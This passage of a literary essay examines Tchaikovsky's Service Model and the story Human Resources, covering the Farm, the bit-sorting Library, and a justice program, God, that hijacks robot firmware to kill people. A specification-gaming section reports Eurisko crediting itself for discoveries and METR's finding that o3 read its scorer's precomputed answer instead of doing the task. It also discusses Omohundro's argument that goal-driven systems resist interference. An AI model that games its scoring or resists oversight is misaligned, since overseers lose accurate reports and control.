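Robodebt also differs from Central Services in who was in charge. The robots are stuck because nobody with authority is left, and they would presumably go back to work if a Grade Seven human walked in. Robodebt had ministers, senior officials and lawyers throughout. After lawyers at Social Services objected to averaging, officials removed the word from the proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services while the proposal was being prepared in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled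 the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, and it did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was too weak.

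## The Farm and the Library: preserving people and books by the letter

After the escape from the crusher, the Wonk finds Uncharles a possible job as a valet to one of the people in the Conservation Farm Project, a living-history museum. She would rather look for the Central Library Archive, where she hopes to learn why civilization collapsed, so they part. The Farm very thoroughly preserves the habits of working people, as the Library does their documents.

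### Life on the Farm

Nearly 14,000 people live on the underground Farm. According to SuperSummary, they commute to pointless jobs through tunnels with artificial rain and subsist on fungus. The project calls them "conscripted volunteers", but Horton (2025), in *Hugo Novel Ballot Review*, calls the place a prison.

Adam, one of the robot orderlies, explains the work to Uncharles in a passage that readers have quoted on Goodreads' *Service Model Quotes*. He considers it vital to maintain the right levels of micromanagement, paranoia and bullying, and to call many meetings. When Uncharles asks what the purpose of the work is, Adam replies, "There is none. This is also believed to be historically authentic."

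The Farm is funny, but it is inaccurate as history. Most office workers in the early twenty-first century produced something that somebody wanted, however dull it was, and they were paid and could resign. The Farm reproduces what a visitor to an office might have noticed in an afternoon but leaves out people's reasons for working there.

The Farm also treats its evidence oddly. Munro quotes a passage about the commute, in which some "deviant humans" suggest working from home and the great minds of the age unite to defend the journey's benefits to body and mind. This sounds like it might be a remnant of employers' arguments for bringing staff back to the office. The accounts of bullying presumably come from employees, since few companies would publicize it. The Farm treats both the employers' propaganda and the employees' complaints as descriptions of how people lived, and reproduces both.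 But a complaint about bullying is evidence that people wanted it to stop, as well as that it happened. In another line on the Goodreads page, a speaker who sounds like the Wonk angrily argues that the only reason to preserve the horrible past is to know that life is better now.

A museum could serve that purpose. Munro compares the Farm to a folk park near his home, where visitors learn something and actors sometimes play the original residents of old Irish buildings. Unlike those actors, who go home in the evening, the Farm's residents can't leave, and the Farm doesn't seem to have any visitors.

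Dr. Washburn, the only human administrator, benefits most from the arrangement, keeping the art and the good food for himself. He hires Uncharles as his valet and insists that the robot call him "Master", so Uncharles also gets what he has wanted since he left the manor. The residents benefit too, because they are alive and fed in a world where most people are neither, but Washburn could feed them without making them commute.

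Uncharles approves of the residents' lives. He hadn't realized that people in the past worked so hard to live like robots, with the same queues and endless repetition. He predicts that the residents must be grateful to have no choices, which is roughly what he would like for himself. At the manor he took his master's words too literally, but here his mistake is to assume, without any instruction, that other people want what suits him, which talking to a few residents might have corrected.

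### How Washburn loses his position

Washburn speaks carelessly to robots. In an exchange that Munro quotes, he snaps at the orderlies, "Tell me they haven't got out", and Adam tells him that they haven't got out. Washburn wanted to know whether they had, but his words were an order to say that they hadn't. The narrator calls Adam's reply "malicious compliance", which suggests that Adam knows what Washburn meant. Charles laid out the traveling suit every day because he had no authority to correct a loosely worded order, whereas Adam seems to use the same literalness to needle his boss.

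The Wonk then gets into the Farm through the ducts, looking for traces of the Library. Washburn catches her and orders the staff to induct her as a resident. But he has also told Uncharles to "be proactive", presumably meaning that a valet should anticipate his master's needs. Uncharles relies on this instruction to get the system password from Adam. The wording doesn't rule this out, though Washburn would certainly have forbidden it if he had thought of it. Washburn has given Uncharles latitude that the master at the manor never did, without explaining what it was for.

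The Library has already deleted the Farm's records from the system and left only its own coordinates. The deleted records included the proof that Washburn was in charge. Since the orderlies can no longer verify his authority, they reclassify him as a conscripted resident and take him away to join the others. The Wonk goes free, presumably because Washburn's order to induct her is no longer valid.

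The orderlies' rule makes some sense, because without it any of the 14,000 people on the Farm could become an administrator by claiming to be one. But a missing record is evidence against Washburn only if the other records are there, and the orderlies have just learned that the whole file is empty. They also count missing information only against the individual, as Robodebt did. With every record gone, nothing proves that the other residents were ever conscripted, so by the same reasoning the orderlies could have let them all go.

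Washburn's fall is satisfying to read, but it doesn't appear to help the people he used to be in charge of, who still have to go to work.

### How the Library stores its collection

Uncharles has met the librarians before. At Central Services, just after the Wonk pulled him off the conveyor, white-robed robots on four-legged machines burst through the wall and smashed the crusher. They regard the destruction of information as an inexcusable crime.

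Their Archive is a fortress in the side of a mountain. Uncharles uses Washburn's name to get himself and the Wonk inside, because the Library's records turn out to hold evidence of Washburn's rank. He has a promotion pending, with temporary Grade Seven privileges. Central Services has been waiting for someone of that rank, so Washburn is the one man who might have restarted the repairs, but he is now commuting underground.

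In a speech quoted on the Goodreads page, a librarian explains that the Archive's founders saw the end coming and wanted to save human knowledge for whoever might come after. They had studied history, thought highly of themselves, and had unlimited funds, so they built their robots as monks and warrior clerics. The order is supposed to protect learning from destruction and deliberate tampering. Copyists transcribe everything by hand across a "data gap" to keep out electronic contamination. Real organizations protect sensitive computers in a similar way, by keeping them off any network.

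When the Archive's contents finally appear on a screen, they are a long run of zeros followed by a long run of ones, because the librarians have broken every document into binary digits and sorted them. In his blog review of the novel, Yevgeniy Brikman picks this as the best joke in the Library.

A three-letter word is enough to show the damage. Computers commonly store each letter of English as eight binary digits, or bits:

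| Letter | Code | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| c | 01100011 | 4 |
| a | 01100001 | 3 |
| t | 01110100 | 4 |

The word "cat" therefore takes up 24 bits, of which 11 are ones and 13 are zeros. The librarians' sorting turns it into 000000000000011111111111. Anyone who finds this string can count the ones, but can't tell where they used to be. There are 24! / (11! × 13!) = 2,496,144 ways to arrange 11 ones among 24 places, and all of them give the same string when sorted. Some of them spell other words, such as "act", "rat", "eat" and "tax", but nearly all the rest are gibberish.

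The librarians could have kept a note of the original order by numbering all 2,496,144 arrangements and writing down which one spelled "cat". That number can take up to 22 bits, and the count of ones needs another 5, so the note would reproduce the 24-bit word in a less convenient form that takes up to 27 bits.

The example also understates how much the Library has lost, because it sorts the word "cat" by itself. The librarians have sorted the bits of the whole collection together, so they no longer know how many ones each document had. If the Archive held a petabyte, which is a million gigabytes, it would contain eight quadrillion bits. After sorting, the only information left in them would be the number of ones, which has at most sixteen digits.

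Munro picks up the phrase "heat death of information" for this. The heat death of the universe is a possible final state in which energy has spread out so evenly that nothing more can happen, and sorting has brought the Archive to a comparable state. Filing like with like works in an ordinary library because each book stays in one piece. A binary digit has no subject and means something only because of its place among the others. In another passage on Goodreads, the librarians praise binary notation for its universality. They are right that it can express any text, but they seem to have concluded that keeping the digits was enough to preserve the text.

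### The rule against duplicates

The books would have survived the bad filing if the Library had kept the originals, but it has a rule against duplicates. When the Chief Librarian offers to preserve Uncharles's experiences for posterity, it turns out that the librarians will have to delete Uncharles afterward, since he would be a second copy. The same rule presumably explains why they wiped the Farm's records and why, as Brikman mentions, they burn books. They rescued Uncharles's fellow robots from a machine that crushed them, yet they would see nothing wrong with destroying him.

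Real archivists are more likely to worry about having too few copies. Disks fail and buildings burn, so a digital archive usually keeps several copies in different places. Stanford University's preservation program for libraries is called LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe". The librarians' rule saves space but makes any copying mistake permanent. It also makes little sense once they have reduced everything to single digits, because applying it strictly would leave them with only one zero and one one.

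The robots were careful, but they never noticed the mistake because it would come to light only when somebody asked for a document back, and the Library was saving its documents for future readers. Its human staff might have asked, but they are dead. Uncharles and the Wonk later run past a chamber that holds the staff's bones. The Wonk may be the first reader in a very long time, and when she asks why civilization collapsed, the librarians can't tell her.

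### Uncharles's paradox

Uncharles points out that the Archive's digits could, in theory, be reassembled in any order. One order would produce the record of his own experiences, so the Library already has countless versions of him. According to SuperSummary, he concludes that the system is both complete and useless. In Brikman's version of the paradox, an Archive that contains all possible knowledge must contain multiple, conflicting versions of itself.

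In either version, the librarians can't add Uncharles to the collection, because he would be a duplicate. They also haven't protected knowledge from tampering, because every true document now has every possible falsification beside it. Borges's library has the same problem, since its true catalog is somewhere among the false ones.

The Chief Librarian freezes. The inner Library shuts down, and the librarians begin to walk into their own furnaces in good order. They may be applying the rule against duplicates to themselves, because if the Archive already contains every possible record, it contains theirs, and the robots themselves are duplicates.

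Uncharles's argument that the collection is complete is flawed, though, because it treats any document that somebody could assemble from the Archive's digits as one that the Archive has. By that standard, a large enough bag of Scrabble tiles contains *Hamlet*. Someone who wants to get the play out of the bag has to know the order of the letters already, and so doesn't need the bag. The Library therefore contains practically nothing. The Chief Librarian could have escaped the paradox by pointing this out, but that would have meant admitting that the librarians had destroyed every document in their care.

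Science fiction has a long tradition of characters disabling machines with words. In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot psychologist drives a mind-reading robot to a breakdown with a dilemma it can't resolve. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, the crew tells an android that everything a certain man says is a lie. The man then says that he is lying, and the contradiction disables the android.

Real software is mostly immune to this, because most programs don't check whether all their stored data is consistent. A database that forbids duplicates will reject the second copy with an error and keep running. A program that proves theorems in standard logic can derive any statement from contradictory assumptions, which makes its results worthless but doesn't stop it from running. A language model would probably write about the paradox without halting.

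Too much work can stop a program. Suppose the Chief Librarian reacts by checking every version of Uncharles against the original. A record of only a thousand bits, half of them ones, has about 2.7 × 10^299 possible arrangements, too many for any computer to check. Attackers exploit this kind of weakness with "zip bombs", small compressed files that expand to a huge size when a program opens them. A well-known one takes up 42 kilobytes and unpacks to about 4.5 petabytes. Programmers guard against this by limiting time and memory, or by having a second program restart the first when it stops responding.

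So it is fairly believable that one badly designed Chief Librarian would freeze. The furnaces are harder to believe, since a sensible designer would not let one robot's unfinished calculation disable the others. But the founders also let the robots sort the bits, so they may not have been sensible designers.

### Specification gaming

The Library, like the crusher at Central Services, is a case of specification gaming. It has collected everything it could reach, converted it to one notation and removed the duplicates, leaving a collection nobody can read. AI researchers have many examples of specification gaming from real systems.

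One early case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko invented rules of thumb for making discoveries and scored each rule by how much it had contributed. One new rule quickly rose almost to the maximum score. Lenat was excited, but couldn't at first see what was so good about it. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery.

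METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, documented a more recent case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's model o3 two sets of tasks and looked for runs in which the model had raised its score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the work. METR found this in 0.7 percent of runs on the first set, which was largely software tasks, and in 30.4 percent of runs on the second, which covered AI research engineering. In one of those tasks, o3 was supposed to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it traced its way into the scoring software, found the correct answer already computed there, and returned that.

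METR suspected that the rate was more than forty times as high in the second set because o3 could see exactly how the scoring worked. That is plausible, but the two sets also differed in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. After one such run, METR asked o3 ten times whether its actions matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

This is where the librarians differ most from o3. They follow a bad rule faithfully and seem to sincerely believe that they have preserved human knowledge. Nobody scores their work, and they gain nothing by sorting the digits. Developers train models like o3 partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Such training can favor looking up the answer in the scoring software without anyone at OpenAI having written a rule for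 it or even thought of it. Evidently, o3 could tell that the user would not have approved of this method.

The two problems also need different fixes. The Library's founders could have prevented the disaster with one more instruction to keep the digits in order, which the monks would have obeyed for centuries. METR can hide the answer from the next model, but a system that has learned to look for easy points may find another way to get them.

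## God's orders and the valet's refusal: obedience with and without understanding

Uncharles and the Wonk escape from the Library through a forgotten door into a wasteland. There Uncharles picks up a signal from something that calls itself God, which offers him a job and warns him to leave the Wonk behind. His reply, as quoted by readers on Goodreads, is "Are you there, God" and "It is me, Uncharles", a joke on Judy Blume's 1970 novel *Are You There God? It's Me, Margaret*, in which a girl takes her worries to God. Although the Wonk has saved him from the crusher, Uncharles goes without her because God has a job for him.

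### Three offers of work

Horton calls God's offers three wishes, and they go wrong much as wishes do in fairy tales. Uncharles wants a household, a human master and work he knows how to do, and God never gives him all of these at once.

God first sends Uncharles to a manor like his old one, which turns out to be an underground bunker with nobody in it. He declines the post. This is a little surprising, since he hadn't seen his first master's death as a reason to stop work. If he only wanted tasks to complete, an empty house would suit him well, because he could still lay out clothes every day. His refusal suggests that he wants his work to serve somebody, or at least that his directives require a living person.

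Uncharles next meets people living wild in the wasteland. They have no use for a valet, and he has none of the skills that would help them survive. According to SuperSummary, they try to crucify him. His old master didn't need a valet either, but he had chosen to keep one and had clothes for him to look after. Uncharles can want to serve people and still be no help to them. He might have learned to carry water or keep watch at night, but it is hard to tell whether he can't learn such things or doesn't consider them a valet's work.

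Uncharles's last post is with King Ubot, a massive robot soldier who rules other robot soldiers. The king's name is probably a pun on *Ubu Roi*, Alfred Jarry's 1896 farce about a greedy man who seizes the throne of Poland. Uncharles hears that the local humans built robot soldiers because humans elsewhere had done so, and they wanted to avoid a "robot soldier gap". The humans on every side have since disappeared, and Publishers Weekly describes combat robots scavenging for parts to keep the battles going. When the king levers open his casing, Uncharles sees a crowd of laborers inside, toiling to keep him running. The army soon tears itself apart and Ubot dies, but the war continues.

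Uncharles wants more than somebody to obey, or King Ubot would have been enough. Ubot gives orders and has a grand title, but a robot presumably doesn't need shaving and nobody gains anything from the war, so working for him is service in name only.

A passage on the Goodreads page explains why the armies wanted robots. A human soldier with "a white feather and a conscience" might decide at the worst moment not to shoot the prisoners, or not to have a war at all. (In Britain during the First World War, women handed white feathers to men out of uniform to shame them as cowards.) The designers removed that risk, and with it one of the few ways the war could have ended once everybody who wanted it was dead.

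All this time Uncharles has been hearing the Wonk's voice, which he takes for a simulation running inside him. In fact, the Wonk has followed him since he left and has been transmitting to him from a homemade rig, disguising her messages as his own thoughts. She now appears in person and proposes that they confront God together.

### God's death sentences

God presides in a ruined civic building. In the waiting room, 22 robots sit holding numbered tickets, but God has not called a number in decades. The Wonk destroys the ticket dispenser, and they force their way to a puppet judge on mechanical arms, through which God speaks.

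God, the old justice program, explains that it found weaknesses in the robots' firmware, their built-in software, that let it control them remotely. It used them to carry out death sentences on the rich people who had survived the collapse, including Charles's master. Manufacturers normally fix such weaknesses with updates. Dawn's *Fiction* (2025) quotes Uncharles's remark that "the end of civilisation has had a negative impact on scheduled updates".

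According to SuperSummary, God's makers programmed it to do justice by their own values, which were harsh toward anyone who produced nothing. God took those values to their logical extreme and applied them to the makers' own class. Charles's master, who had not left his manor in six years, must have been easy to judge as unproductive.

God calls this "malicious compliance", the same phrase the narrator uses for Adam's reply to Washburn at the Farm. God and Adam both know what the humans meant. Charles also knew what was meant when he dealt with the traveling suit, but the only harm he did was to create some extra laundry. God had a great deal of power and nobody left to overrule it. It understands its instructions better than any other robot in the book, and it has killed the most people. Understanding their instructions is therefore not enough to make obedient machines safe, although the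 manor and the Library might suggest that it would be.

God's defense is also weaker than it sounds. Even a very harsh legal system usually tells the condemned person about the trial. Charles's master may not have known he had been sentenced, and if he did find out, it was only when the razor cut him.

### The refusal

At Central Services, the Wonk had told Uncharles that he had caught the Protagonist Virus, an infection that supposedly gives robots free will, and that killing his master was his first free act. She badly wants this to be true. Jeremy Brett explains in *Review of Service Model* that she hopes the robots rose against the people who enslaved them, because that would at least make the end of the world a kind of justice. God, who caused the murder she treats as her best evidence, tells her that there is no such virus and that robots never became self-aware.

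God then takes control of Uncharles, orders him to kill the Wonk, and calls in the robots from the waiting room to help. As Uncharles's hands close around her throat, the Wonk tears off her helmet, revealing a human face. Her parents programmed robots, and she has been disguising herself as one to get about safely.

Uncharles then shuts off his electronic communications, which God is using to control him. He tells the other robots to do the same, and God loses control of all of them.

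Charles can switch off the remote control while he is under it, evidently because God has taken over his hands but not everything else. He couldn't have defended himself this way at the manor, because he had no idea that anyone was sending him instructions. God has now explained why Charles's recording of the murder showed no decision. God could have kept control by first blocking the off switch, or by not explaining how the control worked.

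The Wonk and Uncharles have a tank and could now destroy God, but they use the tank only on the transmitters. In the epilogue, God stays on as an adviser to the small administration they set up in its old building, and they screen what it tells them. Sparing God is somewhat fair, since Uncharles has also killed a man and pleaded that he was only a machine carrying out a command, though unlike God, he didn't choose his victim. Screening God's advice is sensible because God can do harm without a transmitter in someone's firmware, as it did when it separated Uncharles from the Wonk by offering him a job.

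### Why he refused

SuperSummary describes Uncharles's refusal as a decision that arises from no task or directive. That sounds like free will, and SciFi Mind goes further, finding agency and choice in every situation he faces. Brett sees Uncharles gradually stop thinking of himself as the malfunction and start to think that the world is malfunctioning.

The Protagonist Virus is a poor explanation for Uncharles's refusal, even apart from God's denial. A virus is somebody else's software. If one had made him refuse, the refusal would have come from outside him, as the murder did, and it would be strange to call the refusal free and the murder a hack. The epilogue revives the idea when Uncharles quietly influences every robot that links with him, "as though it were catching". He may be passing something on, but it could be as ordinary as a good argument.

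Some of the machines on the road also seem to contradict God's claim that no robot became self-aware. Strange Horizons quotes a haulage robot that can't remember who set its route or why, and that tells Uncharles, "I too crave meaning". The robot may only be repeating a phrase, but if Uncharles has become self-aware, others may have too.

The Meadow Party blog doubts that he has. On its reading, Uncharles resembles someone who has lost his religion but can't give up its habits, and he keeps looking for a human to serve long after the evidence should have stopped him. The blog adds that the solution depends on a human. That is true of much of the plot, since the Wonk rescues him, follows him and reveals her face at the crucial moment, but Uncharles switches off his receiver himself.

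A better reading of his directives could explain his refusal. A valet exists to serve humans, and the Wonk has just turned out to be human, so strangling her would plainly go against his purpose. In a line on the Goodreads page that almost certainly comes from this scene, Uncharles says that the other robots need only listen to their internal logic to learn that they can do their duties better, "whatever they may be", if they control their own bodies.

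This is a good argument and a familiar one in AI research. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect its ability to pursue that goal, including by resisting interference. A robot whose only goal is to vacuum carpets has a reason to cut God off, because it can't vacuum while God is using its arms. Uncharles therefore doesn't have to ask the robots from the waiting room to care about the Wonk or to want freedom.

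But the argument already applied before the Wonk took off her helmet. Uncharles could have used it from the moment God explained the hack, and his hands still went to her throat. Her being human may have supplied what was missing, but he has never treated killing a human as unthinkable. Earlier in the book, he reflects that he would have to hope to murder only "an acceptably small number" of his employers, and the Wonk does not employ him.

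That leaves the possibility that he is fond of her. He would deny it, but not very convincingly. When he explains that the subject of the murder sets off a conflict that uses disproportionate computing power, the Wonk says she has never heard a longer-winded way of saying "it upsets you." When she asks whether they are friends, he answers slowly that he has previously permitted her to formulate a new task for his queue. This is a large concession for Uncharles, since normally only the people he works for may add to the queue.

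He made that concession while he believed she was a broken robot. Brett calls his failure to recognize her the longest-running joke in the book, and Horton thinks any reader will see at once that she is human. The website Robotics Through Science Fiction compares the novel to P. G. Wodehouse's Jeeves stories, about a brilliant valet and his foolish employer, except that here the robot is the clueless one. Uncharles was made to deal with humans, and he has spent most of the book looking for one while walking beside her. He seems to have accepted her word that she was a robot and then treated her human traits as defects. In a passage on Goodreads that must be about the Wonk, he finds her company fatiguing because he has never met a robot with so many "undirected tics and mannerisms".

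The mistake is funny, but it is also the best evidence of Uncharles's affection for the Wonk. He didn't know the Wonk was human until the last few minutes, so he can't have been helping out of duty to a human before then.

However, he left her as soon as God offered him work. The voice he heard afterward was really hers, so it isn't evidence that he missed her. But he did find it believable that some part of him would go on talking in her voice after she had gone.

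Tchaikovsky has the Wonk reveal her human face just before Uncharles acts, so either his directives or his fondness for her could explain the refusal. If she had kept her helmet on, an attempt to save her would have pointed to fondness, because his directives gave him no special reason to save another robot. Most likely, God's confession showed him how to resist, her face gave him a reason that a valet could accept, and he was already attached to her.

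None of this rules out free will. Many philosophers, called compatibilists, hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them, even if earlier causes determined those reasons. By that standard, Uncharles acted freely when he let go of the Wonk but not when he killed his master, whether or not his programming determined what he did. The Wonk was right that he could act freely, but wrong to choose the killing as her example.

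### How the narration keeps the question open

Tchaikovsky tells the story in close third person. The narrator calls Uncharles "he" but stays with what he perceives, often in words he might use himself. Bishop suggested in her interview with Tchaikovsky that this makes the robot's sentience unavoidable. It does make that conclusion very hard to resist, because readers who have spent several hundred pages with a character's hopes and worries will usually assume that the character is sentient.

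But the technique doesn't settle the matter, because the words may be the narrator's. This ambiguity affects the mental states SelfAwarePatterns noticed "that nobody would design a valet to feel". If the feeling were disappointment, Uncharles could be reasoning that he can't feel it, since his makers would have had no use for a disappointed valet, or the narrator could be hinting dryly that he does feel it, even though nobody intended him to.

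The phrase is only about the designers, so it would be true of a valet with no feelings and of one who had developed them by accident. It is a weak argument that Uncharles feels nothing, because nobody would design a valet to cut his master's throat either, and Uncharles did.

The narrator sometimes makes Uncharles's inner life more vivid while appearing to explain it away. After the librarians smash the crusher at Central Services, Uncharles can't decide whether to stay or go. In a passage that Brett quotes, his decision-making software contains two wolf-shaped subroutines, and "He let them fight until one ate the other." The software could be doing something as dull as comparing two priority scores. The wolves come from a popular parable about the good and evil inside a person. Uncharles notes that wolves don't naturally behave this way and blames his undiagnosed defect.

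The blog Runalong the Shelves aptly compares the polite, wry voice of *Service Model* to that of Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. Ishiguro's narrator, the butler Stevens, goes on serving guests while his father dies upstairs. He never says that he is grieving, but people keep asking whether he is all right, and his employer remarks that he seems to be crying. Stevens blames the strain of a hard day. Readers can reasonably infer his grief because he is human and sons generally love their fathers. They infer Uncharles's feelings in the same way, but can't be sure that he has any.

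### Tchaikovsky on robot minds

Tchaikovsky, talking to Bishop, left open whether Uncharles is a "thinking and sapient being" or "simply sentient". Philosophers usually use "sentient" for a creature that can feel and "sapient" for one that can reason or understand. By those definitions, Tchaikovsky grants that Uncharles has feelings, which Uncharles denies, and is unsure only about his intelligence. But he may have used "sentient" more loosely, to mean something like being aware of one's surroundings.

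In Nautilus' *What We Misunderstand About Robots*, Tchaikovsky calls it a fallacy that any real artificial intelligence would try to stop people from turning it off, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. He sees no reason why sapience must come with self-preservation. Humans and spiders have the instinct because they descend from animals that survived, a selection process that robot valets have not gone through.

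He is right about the instinct, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. A robot that wants to be a valet has a practical reason to avoid the crusher, since it can't serve anyone after being crushed. Uncharles lies down for it anyway. According to SuperSummary, he reasons that compression will end the torment of tasks he can't complete. This makes sense if he wants to have no unfinished tasks, because being destroyed achieves that as well as finishing them would, but not if he wants to serve somebody.

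By the time Uncharles reaches God, he seems to want the second thing. He once accepted the crusher, but now he is explaining to other robots why they should keep control of their bodies. He may be becoming conscious, or he may be applying the same logic to better information. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that this question arises partly because the information Uncharles takes in grows more complex.

### The Chinese room

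*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the American philosopher John Searle, contains the best-known argument that a robot like Uncharles could not understand anything. Searle imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. An English rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to send back in response to the ones he receives, and it is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

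If Searle is right, Uncharles never understands what "master" or "murder" means, and his refusal is one more correct output. Having eyes and hands doesn't help, in Searle's view, because a camera would only send more symbols into the Chinese room.

The systems reply holds that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper, in which Searle is only one component, like a computer's processor. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, becoming the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders respond that his head would then contain a second system that does understand it. By this account, the man in the room can truthfully say that he knows no Chinese, but he is no authority on what the system knows. Uncharles may likewise be sincere but unreliable when he says that he doesn't think.

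The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that competence doesn't require comprehension. Evolution produces skilled animals that don't know why they do what they do, and computers do perfect arithmetic without knowing what a number is. Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of such competences. On this view, Charles would have a little comprehension when he lays out the suit, and Uncharles would have more when he works out why God could control him and finds a reason that would move a roomful of strangers.

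Dennett's view suits the novel best because it allows for a robot who changes. On Searle's view, Uncharles understands nothing from the first page to the last.

### Too human, or too much of a treatise

Some readers think Tchaikovsky fails to make Uncharles convincing as a robot. Mogsy, in *Book Review*, complains that Uncharles is supposedly incapable of emotion yet often ponders his existence, in a voice so aloof that it is hard to care about him. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns objects that machines don't decide anything and that the story humanizes them too much, citing Uncharles leaving the line at Central Services. The blog's author replies that nearly all the other robots stay in line, and that Tchaikovsky keeps returning to the question of whether Uncharles really differs from them.

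The contradiction Mogsy points out is real, but it belongs to the character. Uncharles says that he wants nothing, then crosses a continent's worth of ruins looking for a job. The blog Broken Engines, which didn't much like the book either, says that Uncharles would deny wanting a purpose, but his actions show that he is mistaken. People are often wrong about what they want, so this isn't a flaw in the writing. Mogsy's complaint is stronger against the jokes. When a robot's software turns into wolves, Tchaikovsky is borrowing human habits of mind to get a laugh, so he can't entirely avoid writing robots as people in robot suits.

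Broken Engines mainly objects that the novel is a philosophical treatise in disguise. It describes everyone except Uncharles and the Wonk as a sock puppet for some ethical question, finds none of the events plausible, and compares the book to John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, the seventeenth-century allegory in which a man named Christian meets characters with names like Mr. Worldly Wiseman. Nataliya, a Goodreads reviewer, likewise calls the novel a cross between a very long parable and a philosophy treatise. A BookWyrm reader agrees with the book's messages but finds the ending heavy-handed, and would cut King Ubot and some of God's job offers. Dawn finds no important revelation at the end.

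The last part of *Service Model* does include a lecture, in which God explains the fall of civilization to two visitors who mostly listen. Brikman, who enjoyed the novel, also found the ending weaker than the rest. The epilogue borrows a joke from *The Wizard of Oz* that Horton saw coming well in advance. The Wonk gives orders from behind a curtain so that visiting robots will think the orders come from a powerful AI.

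Book and Film Globe's *Book Review* defends the novel's simplicity by comparing it to *Gulliver's Travels*, whose plain premises turn out to hold a good deal of meaning. Horton, who also calls the novel tendentious, was quite moved by it at times. The refusal is a fair test of that charge, because a treatise would have explained why Uncharles let go, and the novel does not. The curtain is also less simple than it looks, since the ordinary man in L. Frank Baum's story pretends to be a wizard so that people will obey him, while here a woman has to pretend to be a machine. Uncharles has persuaded a few robots to take charge of their own bodies, but the new society still depends on most of them doing what they think a computer has told them.

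Cutting Ubot would shorten the book and probably improve its pace, but it would also remove the soldiers whose makers took care to ensure that none of them could refuse orders the way Uncharles refuses God's.

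## How people lost their work in Tchaikovsky's world: "Human Resources" and the collapse

When Uncharles looks for a new master, hardly anyone is left to serve. Tchaikovsky's short story *Human Resources* (2025), set years before the novel, shows an early stage of this collapse. It follows a young man at an investment firm who has to tell other people that they no longer have jobs, and it has no murders or ruins. Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, reprinted the story from a limited promotional release.

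### Tim Stock's twenty dismissals

Tim Stock is twenty-three and has worked for Holring and Baselard for eighteen months. He joined human resources as a trainee, expecting a team of seven, but the firm soon worked out that it needed only him and the head of the department, Mrs. Meyerwinkle. She then took early retirement, probably because she had seen her name on a list of possible redundancies. The firm promoted Tim to replace her, although it is still training him for a job several steps lower.

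In the opening scene he dismisses Judith Pearson, who has been there for five years. He says "we" are letting her go, then changes it to "the company", since he had no part in the decision. She asks for Mrs. Meyerwinkle and then for the managing director, and he can't produce either. She is the ninth person he has dismissed in this round, with eleven to go.

Tim has instructions to blame difficult economic circumstances, but the firm is doing very well, partly because it has replaced expensive people with AI systems that choose investments better. Most of its clients are now automated investment funds. Pearson can't expect much help from the law, because after a generation of cuts to workplace legislation, human resources departments no longer have to even pretend to look after anyone.

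### How the firm looks after Tim

After the last of the twenty meetings, Tim has a training session with Martha Lime, a face on a screen. She teaches him about legislation that has since been replaced by laws that came too late for the course to cover. When she asks for questions, he tells her he doesn't think he can do this. She asks him to clarify. He explains that he is alone in the department, and she asks again in the same words. Eventually she tells him she deals only with the training his contract requires.

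But she does report the conversation. The next morning Selma, the managing director's robot secretary, tells Tim that the firm is worried about him and offers counseling. He has already tried robot therapists and asks for a human one, but the firm's providers have only robots. He pins his hopes on the following week's human resources convention. In earlier years he had met half a dozen other junior executives there, and they had happily complained about their employers.

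This time Tim is the only person present. There are thirty booths, mostly advertising automation, and some of the systems on sale can replace a whole human resources department. The robot staff have put out thirty chairs for the talks, and he sits in one. Other delegates are supposedly attending online, but he can't find them. The robot barman will listen as long as Tim wants to talk, but after an hour Tim notices that its nods and sympathetic noises are repeating.

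Back at the office, he finds a note. The firm has carried out the next round of redundancies automatically, to spare him the stress.

Tim was troubled by having to dismiss people and by having no human colleagues. The firm has solved the first problem by dismissing everybody else, which makes the second as bad as it can be. It has still done well by its own policy that no employee should suffer stress, because the people it dismissed are no longer employees. This is another case of specification gaming, since dismissing an unhappy employee satisfies such a policy as well as cheering him up would.

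Charles had trouble at the manor because he had no authority to ask whether a task still mattered. Martha and Selma constantly ask Tim to clarify, but they can't do much with the answers.

Tim goes to complain to the managing director, Mr. Goodenough. Selma won't let him in, so he dodges round her desk and opens the door. Inside are a huge desk and some executive toys, all covered in dust. The firm let Mr. Goodenough go three weeks ago, and confidentiality agreements kept this from human resources. On the story's rough dates, he may already have been gone when Judith Pearson asked to see him. The firm considered a managing director an unacceptable inefficiency and has not looked for another.

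Tim asks how many human employees are left. Selma checks that he wants to include people working from home or on long-term sick leave, outsourced labor, satellite offices and unpaid interns. He does, and the total is one.

### Why the robots keep him

Selma has just told Tim to direct questions about his dismissal to human resources, where he used to work. He guesses that he still has a job because he can't fire himself. Selma says no and asks, "Without you, what is the point of us, Mr Stock?" The other components of the firm require a human to observe them doing their jobs.

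Selma usually pauses before she answers Tim. The narrator explains that she is working out how to put things to a human, which she finds harder than deciding what to do. She doesn't pause when she tells him why he is there. She may have prepared the statement, as companies often do. It may also be the one thing she doesn't have to rephrase for him, because the firm built robots like her to deal with people, and those robots need people to deal with. That explanation would fit the novel, in which Uncharles turns down a manor because it has no master.

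The ordinary answer to her question is that the firm makes money for its shareholders. Many of them send robots to its meetings, but those robots still report to human owners. Selma doesn't mention the owners, and she seems to think the work is for whoever is in the office.

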